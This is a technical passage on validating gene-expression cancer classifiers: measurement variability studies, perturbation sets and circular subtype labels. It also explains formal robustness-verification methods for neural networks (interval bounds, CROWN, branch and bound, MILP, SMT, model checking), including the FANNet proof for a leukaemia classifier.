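*DeepCC* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a neural network for classifying cancer subtypes, was an early attempt to handle platform differences, batch differences and single patients together. Its inputs are scores for thousands of known gene sets, such as the genes involved in cell division, instead of readings for individual genes. It ranks all the genes in a tumour by activity, then scores each set by how far its members cluster near the top or bottom of the ranking. A platform that lacks some of the genes can still produce most of these scores. The single-sample version rescales the patient's readings to a stored reference group, so it still depends on other patients, but always the same ones.

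Gao and colleagues trained DeepCC, a neural network, on 456 colorectal tumours and tested it on 13 other datasets, where it was more accurate than four other kinds of classifier. It left about 5% of tumours unclassified, while the established colorectal classifier had left about 20%. Both reported a subtype only if its probability was above 0.5. But they did not show that a probability of 0.5 was equally reliable in both classifiers, and an overconfident network would also leave fewer tumours unclassified. The additional tumours that DeepCC classified mostly lay near the boundaries between subtypes, where leaving a tumour unclassified may be the right result.

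Later work on breast cancer used simpler methods. MiniABS uses far fewer inputs and no neural network. *RNA sequencing-based single sample predictors of molecular subtype and risk of recurrence* reports 85% agreement between its predictors and PAM50 in 2,412 patients not used for training. Researchers have made similar comparisons across platforms for brain tumour classifiers that use DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) instead of gene expression.

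### Designing a repeatability and reproducibility study

Repeatability is the agreement between measurements of one sample under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement when the laboratory, operator, instrument or reagent lot changes. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, a standards body for medical laboratories, publishes common study designs for measuring both. *Evaluation of Scopio Labs X100 Full Field PBS*, a study of a system that photographs blood cells, uses two of these designs. For repeatability, staff measured each sample twice per run, in two runs a day for 20 days, for a total of 80 results per sample. For reproducibility, they measured each sample five times a day for five days on each of three devices, for a total of 75.

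Analysts then split the variation into parts. They treat each reading as the sample's true value plus a separate random error for the laboratory, the lot, the run and the single measurement. If these errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

total variance = σ²(laboratory) + σ²(lot) + σ²(run) + σ²(measurement)

The table gives invented figures for one gene, in log2 units, where one unit is a doubling.

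| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats within one run | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Runs in one laboratory | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Reagent lots | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Laboratories | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.040 | 0.20 |

The variance within a run can be calculated directly from the repeats. The variance between runs requires a subtraction, because the average of two repeats still contains half the within-run variance. If the within-run variance is 0.010 and the averages from different runs have a variance of 0.011, the variance between runs is 0.011 − 0.005 = 0.006. The variance between lots and between laboratories can be estimated with the same kind of subtraction. A developer who tested only within one run would find a standard deviation of 0.10, half the real total.

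Nielsen and colleagues did two studies of Prosigna's risk score. In the first, three sites tested five pooled RNA samples in duplicate, with two operators per site, three reagent lots and 18 runs per site, giving 540 results. The standard deviation was below 1 point. In the second, three sites received sections from 43 tumours and each carried out the whole procedure, starting with a pathologist's review. Including the variation from the RNA study, the total standard deviation was 2.9 points. If the measuring step contributed less than 1 point, it accounted for less than 12% of the total variance, and nearly all the rest came from the tissue and its preparation.

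They had set the 4.3 limit on the standard deviation beforehand, on the clinical grounds that a difference of 10 points corresponds to a change of 6 to 7 percentage points in the chance of living ten years without a distant recurrence. With a standard deviation of 4.3, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 6.1, so a tumour that is truly 10 points higher than another will also measure higher 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2.9, it will measure higher about 99% of the time.

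A study with only three sites gives an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation between laboratories. At 95% confidence, the true value could be more than four times as large. Prosigna's maker was one of the three sites in the first study, and all three sites in the second used the same lot of the main test kit.

The choice of samples also affects the measured variation. *Analytical performance of OncoPrism-HNSCC*, on an RNA test for head and neck cancer, deliberately included samples near the decision thresholds, and 60 of 63 repeat results fell in the same category. *Analytical evaluation of TriVerity*, on the infection test, excluded outliers from its standard deviations, while *Analytical Validation of MyProstateScore 2.0—Active Surveillance* kept them all. A laboratory can leave out an outlier only if it would also detect and reject that result in routine use. Nine of the 810 Quartet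 and mixed samples in Wang and colleagues' study were clear failures.

### From replicates to a perturbation set

To build a perturbation set, developers need the standard deviation of each gene's measurement, because the standard deviation of the final score gives little information about which inputs could change it. Errors in gene expression tend to multiply the reading, so the calculation is easier in log2 units. For the total standard deviation of 0.2 in the table, two standard deviations are 0.4, which corresponds to multiplying the reading by between 2^−0.4 = 0.76 and 2^0.4 = 1.32. The measured expression may therefore be anywhere from 24% too low to 32% too high.

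If the errors follow a normal distribution, this range covers about 95% of measurements of one gene. If they are also independent, the probability that all five genes in a five-gene network stay in range is 0.954⁵, or 79%, so about one sample in five would fall outside the perturbation set. For all five to stay in range 95% of the time, each must do so with probability c, where c⁵ = 0.95. This gives c = 0.9898, which corresponds to limits of ±2.57 standard deviations, or ±0.51 log2 units (30% low to 43% high). Both ranges are wider than the ±11% noise tolerance of the leukaemia network.

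The developers then convert the limits to the network's input scale. In the earlier example, the mean was 500 and the standard deviation was 100, so a patient's reading of 600 became 1.0. The wider limits, 420 and 857, become −0.8 and 3.6. The perturbation set for this patient is a five-dimensional box with a range like this for each gene. The box differs from patient to patient because a percentage error changes a high reading more than a low one.

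A box allows any combination of errors, including one gene at its upper limit while another is at its lower limit. Real errors are often correlated. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.2 comes from a shared error of 0.16, which moves all the genes together, and a separate error of 0.12 for each gene (0.16² + 0.12² = 0.2²). The shared error cancels when one gene is compared with another, so the gap between two genes has a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.28 if the errors were independent. At the corner of the box where the two genes err in opposite directions, the gap is six standard deviations from its true value, and almost no real sample would reach it.

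For normally distributed errors, the box still covers at least 95% of samples whatever the correlation, so a network that withstands the whole box is safe in this respect. But if a network fails only at a corner that never occurs, the developers would reject it unnecessarily. They can avoid this by describing the set as a shared shift plus a smaller box for the separate errors, if they have enough replicates to estimate both.

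A laboratory's error is the same for everyone it tests, so the 5% of samples outside the box may be concentrated in a few laboratories, where many patients are affected at once. Replicates of the same RNA also do not capture variation in tumour content. The 0.2 is an estimate too. If it came from 20 independent measurements, the true value could be as high as 0.27, and the limits would widen to 39% low and 63% high.

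### When the label comes from another classifier

The leukaemia network's labels, ALL or AML, came from laboratory tests separate from the expression readings it uses. Subtypes often lack such an independent check. Researchers commonly find them by clustering, in which a program groups tumours with similar expression without being given labels. *Development and verification of the PAM50-based Prosigna breast cancer gene signature assay* reports that clustering supplied the typical subtype profiles even for the commercial test.

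Tumour subtypes found by clustering gene-expression data can change with the patients included, the sample quality and the clustering method. *Tumor Subtype Classification Tool for HPV-associated Head and Neck Cancers* (Li, Garb and colleagues, 2024) compared a trained classifier with new clustering of the same tumours. The two methods agreed on 64 of 83 tumours in one group of patients and 55 of 62 in another, and most of the disagreements were over tumours near the boundary between subtypes.

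The table shows how closely methods for classifying breast cancer agree. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is complete agreement. The staining figures come from *PAM50 Intrinsic Subtypes and Immunity Status in Prognosis of Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*.

| Methods compared | Tumours | Agreement | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
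| Sequencing-based predictor and PAM50 | 2,412 | 85% | 0.78 | *RNA sequencing-based single sample predictors* |
| AIMS and PAM50, same data | 2,412 | 70% | 0.56 | *RNA sequencing-based single sample predictors* |
| AIMS and PAM50, same data | 224 | 69% | 0.49 | Cheang and colleagues |
| AIMS and Prosigna, different platforms | 222 | 54% | 0.30 | Cheang and colleagues |
| Prosigna and BluePrint, another commercial test | 302 | not given | 0.55 | Seo and colleagues |
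| Tissue staining and PAM50, basal-like or not | 111 | 77% | 0.22 | *PAM50 Intrinsic Subtypes and Immunity Status* |

Chance could account for much of the agreement with staining. Most of those tumours were basal-like by either method, so two unrelated methods with the same proportions would have agreed on 70% of them. In the comparison with 54% agreement, both the platform and the calculation differed, but the 69% comes from one set of sequencing data and reflects only the calculation. Changing only the platform can have a smaller effect. In *Genome-driven integrated classification of breast cancer validated in over 7,500 samples* (Ali, Rueda and colleagues, 2014), PAM50 gave the same subtype for 93.7% of 475 tumours measured by both sequencing and microarray. Seo and colleagues cite only 83% for the same kind of comparison in the same tumour collection, perhaps because of different processing.

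Many of the disagreements may have no right answer. Cheang and colleagues found that 50 of the 222 PALOMA-2 tumours were almost as close to a second subtype as to their own. When the two methods agreed, the subtypes predicted how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, but they did so poorly for the 103 tumours on which the methods disagreed. This suggests that some tumours are intermediate and that assigning them to a single class is partly arbitrary.

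Noisy labels also limit what a test can show. Repeat PAM50 assays disagree for 10% of samples, so if each tumour has one true subtype, at least 5% of the labels are wrong on average. A perfect classifier would then score at most 95% against those labels, too low to show that it met a 99% requirement. However, a classifier trained on PAM50 results can reach a high score by copying PAM50's errors.

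### A network trained on its own researchers' clusters

Choosing subtype labels can become circular, as a recent network for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, shows. In *Identification of Tumor- and Immunosuppression-Driven Glioblastoma Subtypes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) clustered 166 tumours by the activity of 35,206 gene sets. They tried two to ten clusters and chose two because survival then differed clearly, although five clusters were slightly more stable (a consistency score of 0.86 against 0.84). Survival was 313 days for the 57 patients in the first cluster and 452 days for the 109 in the second. The average silhouette width, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are well separated, was only 0.13.

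They then selected nine genes, using expression differences between the two clusters and links with survival, and trained a network with one hidden layer of five units to predict the cluster. It reached an AUC of 0.94 when they repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest. But they had already used all 166 patients to define the clusters, and apparently to select the genes, so the test patients were not really new. The nine genes can largely reproduce a grouping made from the same measurements, but the AUC is not evidence that the grouping is correct.

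In a later analysis of the same 166 patients, the network put 98 in the first subtype and 68 in the second. At least 41 patients must have moved from the second cluster to the first, so the network's labels match the original clusters for at most 75% of patients. The network could still have an AUC of 0.94 if the cutoff between the classes was badly placed, but the article does not explain the difference in counts.

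To validate the network externally, the researchers applied it to 85 Chinese patients. Survival and gene activity differed between the predicted subtypes much as before, which is some evidence that the network detects a real difference. However, these patients had no independent subtype labels, so the researchers could not calculate the network's accuracy. They still recommend different chemotherapy for the two subtypes, based on cell-line data.

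A better reference standard would come from outside the expression data, such as response to treatment or a genetic change visible in the DNA. Many subtypes of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) have such a standard, because a specific gene fusion defines them and a laboratory can test for it separately. Some subtypes lack one, including BCR::ABL1-like ALL, which doctors originally defined by an expression pattern that resembles that of leukaemia with the BCR::ABL1 fusion in patients without the fusion. A classifier for this subtype therefore has to be judged partly against another classifier.

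## Proving that a small input change cannot alter the diagnosis

Developers need to know whether the classifier gives the same class everywhere in a patient's perturbation set. Testing cannot prove that it does, because the set contains infinitely many points and a test covers only some of them. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave a network that classifies handwritten digits an image of an eight and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack program searched for a change that would alter the classification, taking 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, but the network still classified the worst image the program found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a permitted image that the network classified as a two.

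Formal verification replaces this kind of search with a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that covers every point in the set.

### Local robustness as a formula

Let x₀ be the patient's normalised readings, S(x₀) the perturbation set around them, and fⱼ(x) the network's score for class j. If c is the class that the network gives at x₀, the network is locally robust at x₀ when:

for every x in S(x₀) and every class j ≠ c, f_c(x) > fⱼ(x)

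With two classes there is only one comparison, so the formula reduces to the margin, m(x) = f_c(x) − fⱼ(x). The network is robust around the patient if the lowest margin in S(x₀) is above 0. A verifier can leave out softmax because it keeps the scores in the same order.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses a stricter definition, in which c is the true class. A network that misclassifies a patient fails this definition, but it can still pass the looser one if every altered input gets the same wrong class. The share of test patients who meet the stricter definition therefore cannot exceed the ordinary accuracy, so for the leukaemia network it is at most 32 of 34.

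Each proof covers one patient. If a verifier succeeded for all 34 test patients, it could still, by the same calculation that applies to errors, fail for up to about 8% of future patients. For a small network, a laboratory could avoid this uncertainty by running the verifier on every new sample.

### Proved, counterexample or undecided

Most verifiers look for a counterexample, a point x in S(x₀) where m(x) is 0 or less. If the verifier shows that no such point exists, it has proved robustness. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that point. The result can also be "undecided", when the calculation is too rough or time runs out, and the network may still be robust around that patient. Many tools report "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample, because the terms refer to whether a counterexample exists.

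A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. A clinic can tolerate an incomplete verifier, which leaves more patients' cases undecided, but an unsound one could certify a diagnosis that a small measurement error would reverse. The annual competition for these tools also treats wrong answers as far worse than undecided cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

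A complete verifier run with a time limit also leaves some cases undecided, but Tjeng and colleagues point out that users can settle more of them by allowing more time.

### A network with two inputs

The following network is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

m = h₂ − h₁ + 0.2

A patient has the readings (2, 1), so h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2 and the margin m is 1.2. The diagnosis stays the same as long as m is positive. The table gives the lowest margin that each of two methods can guarantee, and the true lowest margin, when both readings may change by up to the stated amount. A positive guaranteed margin proves that no change within that amount can alter the diagnosis.

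| Allowed change | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ±0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ±0.58 | −1.12 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| ±0.65 | −1.4 | −0.25 | −0.1 |

Neither method ever gives a figure above the true one, because both are sound.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method replaces every number in the network with a range. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and its half-width r. For a layer with weights W and biases b:

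new centre = Wμ + b

new half-width = |W|r

Here |W| is the weights with their minus signs removed. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the range.

At ±0.5, the input to h₁ has centre 1 and half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it runs from 0 to 2. The input to h₂ runs from 1 to 3. ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 1 − 2 + 0.2 = −0.8. Because this is negative, it does not show whether the diagnosis can change.

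The bound is so low because the method treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same readings. h₂ falls to 1 only at (1.5, 0.5), and h₁ rises to 2 only at (2.5, 0.5), so no sample can produce both values together. This loss of precision can grow quickly with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used intervals for some intermediate steps of a more precise method, and the final bounds moved by up to 5.64 in networks with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

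Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, meaning that any proof they give is valid, but they can fail to prove some diagnoses stable even when they are. They take about as much computation as running the network twice, so they suit a first pass over many patients, especially with small perturbation sets. In the example, they prove that the diagnosis cannot change for perturbations up to ±0.3.

Verifiers can lose a little less precision by bounding the margin directly instead of each class score. Suppose the scores are 3h and 2h, where h lies between 1 and 2. Separate bounds of 3 to 6 and 2 to 4 allow a margin as low as −1. But the margin equals h, so it is at least 1.

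Developers who can still retrain the network can train it to give tighter interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues made the bounds much tighter by adding the worst-case scores from the interval calculation to the quantity that training minimises, and slowly increasing the size of the permitted change. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1, this left 2.23% of test images without a proof of the correct class, compared with 3.67% for the best earlier method. A retrained network is a new classifier, so its accuracy needs testing again.

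### Linear relaxation

Interval bounds discard the formula that connects each unit to the inputs, and linear relaxation keeps it. At ±0.5, x₁ − x₂ never falls below 0, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ throughout the box, and h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting both gives:

m = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.2 = 2x₂ − 0.8

The x₁ terms cancel. The lowest margin occurs at x₂ = 0.5 and is 0.2, so the network is robust.

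At ±0.58 the input to h₁, written y, runs from −0.16 to 2.16. The unit can now be either off (output 0) or on (output y), and Tjeng and colleagues call such a unit unstable. No single straight line describes it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that encloses each unstable unit between two straight lines. For an input between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are:

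λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and here it is 0.931(y + 0.16). Because m subtracts h₁, the lowest margin depends on the upper line:

m ≥ 0.069x₁ + 1.931x₂ − 0.949

The lowest value of a linear formula over such a box is its value at the centre minus the allowed change times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here that is 1.12 − 0.58 × 2 = −0.04, which is negative, so it does not prove that the diagnosis stays the same. The triangle relaxation is named after the triangular area between the ReLU curve and the upper line. It uses both 0 and y as lower lines, while CROWN keeps only one, but the lower line makes no difference in this example.

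In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the margin and works back through the layers to the inputs. At each unit it uses the upper or the lower line, depending on the sign of the weight carried back to that unit. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope λ of every unit to raise the final bound. The method also works with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, since lines can bound these too.

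Linear relaxation is sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs are correct but it can fail to prove that a diagnosis is stable when it is. In 2018, CROWN, a method of this kind, took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 units. Linear relaxation is the natural choice for patients whose diagnoses interval bounds cannot prove stable, and for networks too large for an exact method.

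### Branch and bound

The shortfall at ±0.58 comes entirely from the straight line that replaced h₁. Branch and bound removes this shortfall by treating the unit's two states as separate cases.

If h₁ is on, the margin is m = 2x₂ − 0.8 as before, which is at least 0.04 because x₂ is at least 0.42. If h₁ is off, m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, which is at least 2.04 because x₂ is at least as large as x₁, and x₁ is at least 1.42. The two cases cover the whole box and the margin is positive in both, which completes the proof.

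In a larger network, the verifier computes a new bound in each branch, discards the branch if the bound is positive, and splits it again otherwise. Once every unit in a branch is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can calculate its minimum exactly. The number of units is finite, so the process must end, and branch and bound with exact calculations at the last step is both sound and complete for ReLU networks.

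At ±0.65, the lowest margin with h₁ on is 2 × 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.1. The point (2, 0.35) has this margin, with h₁ = 1.65 and h₂ = 1.35. The network gives the other class there, which disproves the claim that changes of up to ±0.65 cannot alter the diagnosis. The true limit for this patient is ±0.6, where the lowest margin is exactly 0 and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

Developers should check whether a counterexample could occur in a real sample. Suppose a shared laboratory error moves both readings together by up to 0.5, and each reading also has its own error of up to 0.15. The point (2, 0.35) is then impossible, because it leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers x₂ by 0.65. But (1.5, 0.35) is possible and also has a margin of −0.1. Dismissing the first counterexample as unrealistic would miss this realistic one, so it is better to add these error limits to the verifier's constraints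 and run it again.

A verifier can also divide the ranges of the inputs instead of splitting on units. At ±0.58, cutting the range of x₁ in half gives a proof for the upper half but leaves a bound of −0.013 for the lower half. Cutting the lower half again gives bounds of 0.008 and 0.04, so the proof needs three boxes, compared with two cases for the split on h₁. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe input splitting as well suited to networks with few inputs. A classifier that uses five genes is one such network, but an image with 50,176 pixels has far too many ranges to divide.

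When linear relaxation cannot settle whether a small input change could alter a patient's diagnosis, the next step is branch and bound. Its leading implementation, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds for thousands of branches at a time on a graphics processor.

### Mixed-integer and SMT solving

General-purpose solvers can do the same job if developers translate the network into a form that they accept. A mixed-integer linear program consists of linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng and colleagues describe an unstable unit h = ReLU(y), with y between l and u, by four inequalities and a switch a that is 0 or 1:

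h ≥ y, h ≥ 0, h ≤ y − l(1 − a), h ≤ u × a

The first and third inequalities force h to equal y when a = 1, and the second and fourth force h to be 0 when a = 0, so the encoding is exact. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe the triangle relaxation.

In the ±0.58 case, a solver would first find a = 0.5 at the point (1.42, 0.42), where the relaxed inequalities allow h₁ to be 1.08 instead of the correct 1.00. The margin there appears to be −0.04. The solver would then try a = 0 and a = 1 separately and get the same two positive results as the split on h₁.

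Units that are always on or always off need no switch, so tight bounds on each unit's range make the problem much smaller. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits. When their program first calculated each unit's range for only the permitted changes to the image, it took 3.5 seconds per image on average and examined about two branches. When it calculated the ranges for all possible images instead, it took 58 seconds and examined about 650 branches.

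Instead of minimising the margin, a mixed-integer solver can find the smallest input change that alters the diagnosis, which is 0.6 in the example. For each patient, a developer can compare this distance with the laboratory's measurement error. The solver can handle any perturbation set that linear inequalities can describe, including a shared shift combined with separate errors.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to handle ReLU. The solver gives each unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and considers a unit's two states, active and inactive, separately only if the repairs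 fail.

To check whether m can be 0 or less at ±0.58, such a solver might start with the point (1.42, 0.42), h₂ = 0.84 and h₁ = 1.04. These values make m equal to 0, but the input to h₁ is 1.00, so its output cannot be 1.04. Correcting h₁ raises m to 0.04. After more failed repairs, the solver would split the problem into two cases for h₁, find a contradiction in each, and report a proof that m stays above 0.

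Both kinds of solver are sound and complete in principle, but slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex can take several hours to find the nearest counterexample for a single input to a network with five inputs and 300 units. Tjeng and colleagues' program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at this task. Mixed-integer solving is a good choice when developers want the distance to the nearest counterexample for a small or medium-sized network. SMT solving is a good choice when the property combines several conditions with "and", "or" and "if".

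These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues report that some tools in the competition gave counterexamples whose stated outputs differed from those of the standard software for running networks. Rounding is unlikely to affect a proof with a margin of 0.04, but it could invalidate one with a margin of 0.0000001.

### Model checking

Engineers developed model checking for hardware and software. They describe a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. The checker then tests every state the system can reach against a stated rule. If a state breaks the rule, the checker returns the steps that lead to it.

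Developers can apply model checking to a classifier by restricting the noise to a finite list of values, such as whole percentages. With five genes and noise from −11% to +11%, there are 23 values per gene and 23⁵, or about 6.4 million, combinations. Many checkers group similar states instead of visiting them one by one. The method is sound and complete for the listed values but does not cover the points between them.

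In the two-input example, checking the ±0.65 box in steps of 0.25 from the centre covers 25 points. The lowest margin among them is 0.2, so the check would pass even though (2, 0.35) is a counterexample. Some model checkers avoid this problem by passing continuous ranges to an SMT solver, which makes the result as strong as that solver's.

Model checking is most useful when the network's arithmetic uses whole numbers, or when the rule concerns a sequence of events, such as a no-call followed by a repeat sample. Naseer and colleagues used it for the leukaemia network.

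### Why exact verification is NP-complete

A complete verifier may have to consider every on/off combination of the network's unstable units. With n unstable units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 units and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300. Better software can often avoid checking most of them, but probably no method is fast for every network.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. The hardest of these are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all, and nobody has found one. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in a given set leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues published a proof, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired several gaps in it.

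One part of the proof shows that a "yes" answer, meaning that a counterexample exists, is easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed checking the counterexample itself, but they did not show that when the answer is "yes", there is always a counterexample with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check the on or off state of every unit. Once these states are known, only linear inequalities remain, which computers can solve quickly. The missing limit on the number of digits follows from the same argument.

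The other part shows that verification is at least as hard as a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT. This asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", each with three alternatives. Bollig shows how to turn any such list into a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For each clause, the network calculates 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C). The result is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. For "not A" it uses 1 − A in place of A.
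3. The network adds up the results, which gives the number of satisfied clauses.
4. For each input it also calculates ReLU(A − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − A) − 0.5, which is 0 only if A is exactly 0 or 1.

The verifier must then check whether any input makes every result in step 4 equal 0 and the total in step 3 equal the number of clauses. Such an input exists only if all the clauses can be true together, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3SAT fast.

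Deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete, because it is the complement of the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that none exists.

Sälzer and Lange found that verification stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so a simple design does not guarantee fast verification. The problem becomes easy if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, and having few inputs also helps. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary through the input space. With five inputs, 20 such boundaries divide the space into at most 21,700 regions, so only about 2% of the roughly one million on/off combinations can occur. An exact proof is therefore realistic for a small gene-expression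 classifier.

### Properties beyond local robustness

A network can be locally robust around every test patient and still behave in ways that a haematologist would reject. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes each property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For local robustness, the precondition is that the input lies in the perturbation set, and the postcondition is that the class stays the same. Verifiers that check local robustness can also check many other properties written this way. Albarghouthi considers choosing the right properties harder than proving them, and for a diagnostic classifier the choice requires clinical knowledge.

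Some markers should move the result in one direction only. CD33 is typical of myeloid cells, so a classifier that uses it should never switch from AML to ALL because the CD33 reading rises while the other genes stay the same. If m is the margin in favour of AML and i is the position of CD33 among the inputs, the property is:

for all x and x′ in the intended range, if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other readings are equal, then m(x′) ≥ m(x)

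The formula contains two inputs, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU units. For a very small network, checking the slopes is simpler. In the two-input example, the slope of m with respect to x₂ is 0, 1 or 2, depending on which units are on, so raising x₂ never lowers the margin.

When h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the margin has a slope of −1 with respect to x₁. If x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 takes the margin from 0.2 to −0.8 and changes the class. These inputs are far from the patient at (2, 1), so the proof of local robustness at ±0.5 does not cover them.

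Developers need a biological reason for each such requirement. Even if a gene is more active in AML on average, higher activity may not be evidence of AML in every combination with other genes, and enforcing a false rule could make the classifier worse.

Range properties limit the output over a whole region of inputs that is not centred on a particular patient's data. Katz and colleagues proved several for 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For example, they proved that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if it is close and on a collision course.

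A comparable rule for a gene-expression classifier concerns failed measurements. If all five readings are below the level that the instrument can detect, the laboratory should issue a no-call. Suppose the laboratory reports a class only when its softmax value is at least 0.8. With two classes, this corresponds to a difference between the scores of at least ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The property is then:

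for all x with every reading below the detection limit, −1.39 < m(x) < 1.39

This contains no exponentials, so a verifier for linear properties can handle it. But the region is usually much larger than one patient's perturbation set and makes more units unstable, so the proof is likely to take longer.

The same conversion can be used to prove a weaker form of robustness for classifiers that issue no-calls. With a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a difference of 0.85, the patient with a margin of 1.2 gets a result. At ±0.65 the lowest margin is −0.1, so a measurement error within that range could turn the report into a no-call but never into the opposite diagnosis. A laboratory might accept this for some patients, because a repeat sample does less harm than the wrong drugs.

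Developers who replace a network with a smaller or updated one can try to prove that the two always give the same class. Albarghouthi notes that two networks are very unlikely to agree on every conceivable input. Proving agreement becomes realistic if the proof covers only readings close to those of real samples. A counterexample is then a set of readings on which the networks disagree, and a specialist can decide which one is right.

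## The verified leukaemia classifier and what its proof covers

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact proof for the leukaemia network, which has five inputs and 20 hidden units. The proof covers the 32 test patients whom the network classifies correctly, and shows that their classifications stay the same when the five gene readings are each wrong by up to 11%, in any combination of whole percentages. In 2023, Naseer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a faster version, FANNet+, and found the same limit.

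### The data and the network

Golub and colleagues' dataset has 7,129 expression readings for each of its 72 patients. The FANNet researchers reduced these to five using minimum redundancy maximum relevance, which selects genes that separate the classes well without duplicating one another. They refer to the five genes only by number, so a haematologist cannot judge whether the choice makes biological sense. They also do not state whether they chose the genes using only the 38 training patients' data. If the test patients influenced the choice, the test accuracy of 94.12% is too high.

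The trained network classified all 38 training patients correctly, but this is weak evidence that it would work on new patients, because it has 141 parameters and was fitted to only 38 examples. The published descriptions of the network differ slightly. The 2019 article gives six inputs and two outputs, but 141 parameters match a network with five inputs and one output: 100 weights and 20 biases for the hidden units, then 20 weights and one bias for the output. The sixth input may be the constant that supplies the biases. Anyone repeating the proof would have to settle this first, because they need the exact network.

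### How FANNet finds the noise tolerance

FANNet uses nuXmv, an existing model checker, and works through the patients one at a time:

1. The researchers translate the trained network into nuXmv's language, together with each gene's mean and standard deviation in the training data. They check that this model gives the known class when there is no noise.
2. They choose a wide noise range. For each gene, the model may pick any whole percentage in that range and change the raw reading by it.
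3. The model standardises the altered readings, runs the network and compares the result with the patient's true class.
4. If any choice of percentages gives the wrong class, nuXmv returns it as a counterexample. The researchers narrow the range and try again.
5. They stop when nuXmv proves that no counterexample remains.

The network's noise tolerance is the range that works for every correctly classified patient, so the least tolerant patient determines it.

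The gene in the earlier example had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. At ±11%, a patient's reading of 600 can vary from 534 to 666, so the network's input can vary from 0.34 to 1.66. The error of the scanner that read 10% too high is within ±11%, and the proof shows that it would not have changed the class of any of the 32 patients.

The 2019 version treated every combination of noise percentages as a separate state, which made it slow. FANNet+ treats the noise as an unknown and needs only three states: the start, a correct result and a wrong result. It checks that the result is correct whenever the noise is within the limit. The average time per patient on the leukaemia network fell from as much as 2.4 hours to under a second.

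At ±11% noise, a much simpler program could have given the same guarantee by testing every combination of whole percentages. With 6.4 million combinations for each of the 32 patients, this requires about 206 million runs of a network that needs only 120 multiplications per run, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Naseer and colleagues found that exhaustive testing was faster than the 2019 version of FANNet on small noise ranges, but that the time and memory needed for exhaustive testing grew more quickly as the range widened. At ±40% there are 3.5 billion combinations per patient, so a model checker is more useful.

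### How much noise each patient can withstand

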